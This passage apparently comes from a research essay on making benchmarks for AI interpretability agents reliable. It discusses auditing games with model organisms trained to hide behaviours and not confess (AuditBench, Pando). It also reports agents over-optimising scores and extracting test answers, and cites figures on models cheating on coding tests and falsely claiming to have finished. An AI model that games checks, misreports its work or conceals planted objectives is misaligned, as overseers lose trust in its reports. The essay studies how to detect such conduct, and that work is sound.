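The easiest precaution is to measure a score's noise before releasing the problem. Chanin's minimum reliable difference covers variation between repeated evaluations, but a language model acting as judge can also report a match where there is none. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how often this happens. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They then applied the judge for one quirk to a tool's output on models with a different quirk. One tool was the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they would favour at the model's output. In comparisons of two ways of mixing the training data, the logit lens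 often scored below the level that the mismatched judge produced, so a ranking based on those scores would have reflected noise.

*Random and simple baselines* expose invalid scores, as the partly frozen SAEs and the word-counting classifier did, but the baseline has to be able to work. In a suite of models called Pando, each model follows a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a released Pando model that had learned to answer with a single word and gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. Asking that model for its reasons looks useless, which makes any interpretability tool look better by comparison.

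Hidden test sets protect against over-optimising for particular examples and against agents that extract the answers. Chen and colleagues never told the agents about their extra benchmark and used the operating system to block access to its data. The hidden examples also need to come from a different source from the visible ones, or they may contain the same shortcuts, as Wen and colleagues' harder mathematics problems did.

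Testing on *several models* reveals methods that work well on only one. Szablewski and colleagues trained the same quirks into two small models, OLMo and Gemma, and found that the training method that best hid a quirk in one model was sometimes not the best in the other.

Reporting several metrics separately makes over-optimisation easier to see. For example, it showed that Chen and colleagues' agents had raised their score on a single jailbreak benchmark while improving almost nothing else. But when the scores conflict, someone still has to decide which to rely on.

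*Predictions about new interventions* test validity more directly, because a description that merely fits the existing data has no advantage in predicting an experiment nobody has run. The extra mention of Mary, which made GPT-2 choose the wrong name more often, was such a test. The agent has to commit to its prediction before the experiment is run, and a problem could ensure this by freezing predictions, as Chen and colleagues froze their agents' descriptions of methods. The predictions should be ones that a rival explanation would get wrong, because an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, as it can when it activates a dormant pathway.

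*Human review of the method* is mainly a defence against gaming. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Review seems practical at present, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking their agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them. To make review easier, Chen and colleagues tied each approval to the exact code that a monitor had read, so any edit cancelled it. Reviewers are better at spotting a broken rule in code than at noticing that a metric no longer measures what it was meant to, and Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more as the volume of work grows.

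### Auditing games

Researchers can check a score more directly by planting the ground truth themselves. SynthSAEBench plants features, and InterpBench plants circuits. In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a language model, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. Researchers call the altered model a *model organism*.

In the 2025 Anthropic game that Google DeepMind praised, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that graded its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators found this objective. Taylor and colleagues later ran a game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify them. The four teams in the first game were too few to give a useful success rate, and people can't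 play again once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which investigated the same model that Marks and colleagues had trained.

AuditBench extends this to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods. The stricter method directly penalised confessions.

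The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It finished by submitting ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of tool and model had 16 runs. Some of the average success rates were:

| Extra tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0 |
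| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Dictating the start of the reply, with a helper | 51.6 |
| Reports from Petri audits | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the tools in the second, third and fourth rows did no better than chat alone. These three tools work without access to the model's activations, and no tool that needs that access performed as well. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

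The ten-guess rule makes success easier than it sounds, because a successful audit could report one real fault and nine imaginary ones. The score therefore measures whether the agent thought of the right answer, but not whether it knew that answer was right.

A poor result also doesn't show whether the tool or the agent failed. Agents given the raw-text tool without a helper never used it in two-thirds of runs. In another case, in a model that cheated on coding tests, an SAE found latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The clue was relevant, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". To separate the two causes, they also scored the tools' raw output for clues to the behaviour.

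SAEs did help with one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation. On one model, they raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But that model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had set aside for developing their tools, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be on an unfamiliar model. Three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

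The training method strongly affected the results. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of audits when the model had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, and on 22.2% when it had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first kind of model. On the second, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone. A benchmark with only the first kind would have made these tools look useful in general.

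Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour trained narrowly into a model may leave clearer traces than one that arises gradually. They also didn't match how strongly each model showed its behaviour, so some models may have been easier to audit because they misbehaved more often.

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until the models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tested tools including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its average accuracy was 41.1% on models trained directly and 16.3% on models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. It was 10.8% in the most realistic version, where the researchers worked the quirk into the data from a late stage of the model's original training. Changing the order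 of the training data made little difference in the one family where they tested it, so the gaps are probably not due to chance.

These results make it likely that common benchmarks overstate how well interpretability tools work. They don't show by how much, because the models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless. A quirk that is harder to read is also not necessarily more natural, because imitating another model might hide a quirk in a way that ordinary training doesn't.

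Wang, Bau and Wallace tried to measure naturalness by comparing a model organism with the original model on five things: how reliably it shows the planted behaviour, its general knowledge, its quality in conversation, whether a judge can distinguish its written reasoning from the original's, and whether the change in its activations reveals the behaviour. All 11 earlier studies in their comparison reported the first, but none reported all five. Their table lists only the first for AuditBench, which slightly understates its checks, since AuditBench also tested whether its models still followed instructions.

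The checks did find damage. The Pando models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation but only 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning. One remedy is to average the weights:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

For one model with a planted medical bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. Lowering q further restored more of the original model's abilities, but at 0.6 or below the bias became too weak to count.

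The relationship between naturalness scores and how well interpretability tools work is less clear. Among 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, those with more general knowledge were *easier* for the logit lens to read, with a rank correlation of 0.76. If realistic models were always harder to read, this correlation would be negative. In the medical models, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about a racial bias when medical accuracy was higher (0.49), but less about a gender bias when conversation was better (−0.40). Wang and colleagues conclude that the checks predict how much a tool will reveal, but the direction varies with the bias and the check, so nobody could use the checks to correct a tool's score. Many of the medical models were also different settings of the same training run, so they aren't independent evidence. Wang and colleagues also warn that their checks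 are proxies that someone could over-optimise.

It makes sense for a problem writer to plant each behaviour in several ways, keep some of those ways secret, and report the results for each way separately. If planted behaviours are generally easier to find than natural ones, a tool's failure to find them is more informative than its success.

### Rewriting "raise explained variance at L0 = 50 on one model"

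An agent could meet this goal with an encoder that fits noise, a lucky seed or a connection that bypasses the latents, and none of these would help anyone understand the model. A better version has to begin with what the SAE is for. Suppose the author wants latents that people can use to detect and edit concepts:

| Line | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Claim | On unfamiliar language models, the method gives SAEs whose individual latents detect concepts better than existing designs do, without making edits less precise |
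| Primary score | sae-probes with one latent, at L0 = 50, with a fixed dictionary size and training budget |
| Smallest gain that counts | 0.02 on each hidden model, averaged over five new seeds, with no reliable fall in RAVEL |
| Baselines | Tuned BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs; the new method with a partly frozen decoder; the new method on a model with random weights; an ordinary probe |
| Hidden tests | Three models, concepts from new sources, altered synthetic data and frozen predictions about steering |
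| Forbidden routes | Bypassing the latents, training on the test concepts, choosing seeds, or changing how L0 counts active latents |
| Warning sign | Two further gains of 0.02 in the visible score with no gain in the hidden ones |

The *claim* names a use, so a result can contradict it. The original goal made no claim beyond the number itself.

Sae-probes is a reasonable primary score because it was the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit. But it doesn't take the latents' directions into account, so an entry must also not lower the RAVEL score. Explained variance is reported only to detect broken SAEs, not to rank entries.

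The *smallest gain* depends on how much the score varies when someone retrains the same design. Suppose the author measures this before release and finds a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of a thousand equally good variants would then lead by about 0.032 through luck alone, so the final comparison uses new seeds. With five seeds for the new method and five for the baseline, the standard error of the difference is

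0.01 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.0063

A gain of 0.02 is then about 3.2 standard errors, so a method with no real advantage would reach it on a given model less than once in a thousand tries. The author still has to decide whether 0.02 is large enough to be useful, and defend that decision.

Each baseline rules out a different explanation. If the version with a partly frozen decoder improves just as much, the gain doesn't depend on learning better directions. If the method improves the score on a random model just as much, the gain may have little to do with what the real model learned. An ordinary probe shows whether someone who has labelled examples needs an SAE.

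For the hidden tests, the agent submits code and the organisers train the SAEs, which makes the answers harder to extract. The altered synthetic data has different feature frequencies and correlations because an agent could otherwise tune its method to SynthSAEBench. For the predictions, the agent names 50 latents and describes how amplifying each one will change the model's writing. People then try to match the descriptions to the latents without being told which belongs to which. The organisers could also run an audit in the style of AuditBench with and without the SAE, but they should report it separately because the result depends partly on how well the auditor uses the tool.

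The list of *forbidden routes* will be incomplete, as the precautions of Wen and colleagues were, so a person should read the winning code and reject any route that defeats the stated claim, even if no rule mentions it.

Someone outside the project needs to watch for the *warning sign*. Each time the visible score rises by 0.02, that person runs the hidden tests on the current best method without telling the agent the result. If the hidden scores have stopped improving, the person retrains the method with new seeds. If the visible gain then disappears, it was noise. If it persists while the hidden scores stay flat, that suggests over-optimisation, or invalidity if the hidden scores never rose. These checks use only one hidden model and leave the other two for the final test, because deciding when to stop is also a way of selecting results.

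### What the rewrite costs and misses

The original problem needed one SAE per attempt. In the rewrite, a final entry needs ten SAEs for the two remaining hidden models and at least four more for the frozen and random controls. The organisers must also train 30 baseline SAEs (two designs × three models × five seeds), which they can reuse for later entries.

Human time may be the larger expense. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour running an agent. At those rates, an eight-hour day of human review costs about as much as 300 hours of an agent's work. The hidden tests also become less reliable with each published result, which gives later entrants a clue about what succeeds on them.

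The strict threshold will reject some real progress. With the same variation between seeds, a method with a true gain of 0.01 would pass on a given model about 6% of the time, and one with a true gain of 0.03 about 94% of the time. Several small improvements might add up to something useful, but the author would have to test them together.

The rewrite is also weak at testing for behaviours that nobody thought to include, which is where people most want help from interpretability. Nearly all its tests begin with a named concept, so an SAE could pass them and still lack a latent for a rare, dangerous behaviour outside them. An audit might reveal the gap, but only for behaviours resembling those the organisers planted.

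Its measures also share the assumption that one latent with one direction is the right way to represent a concept. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem with ten papers that all conclude a model is safe. The papers would justify great confidence if treated as independent evidence, but they could all be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption. Likewise, sae-probes, RAVEL and the synthetic data could all favour a method that misdescribes features spread over several directions, as the days of the week are in some models.
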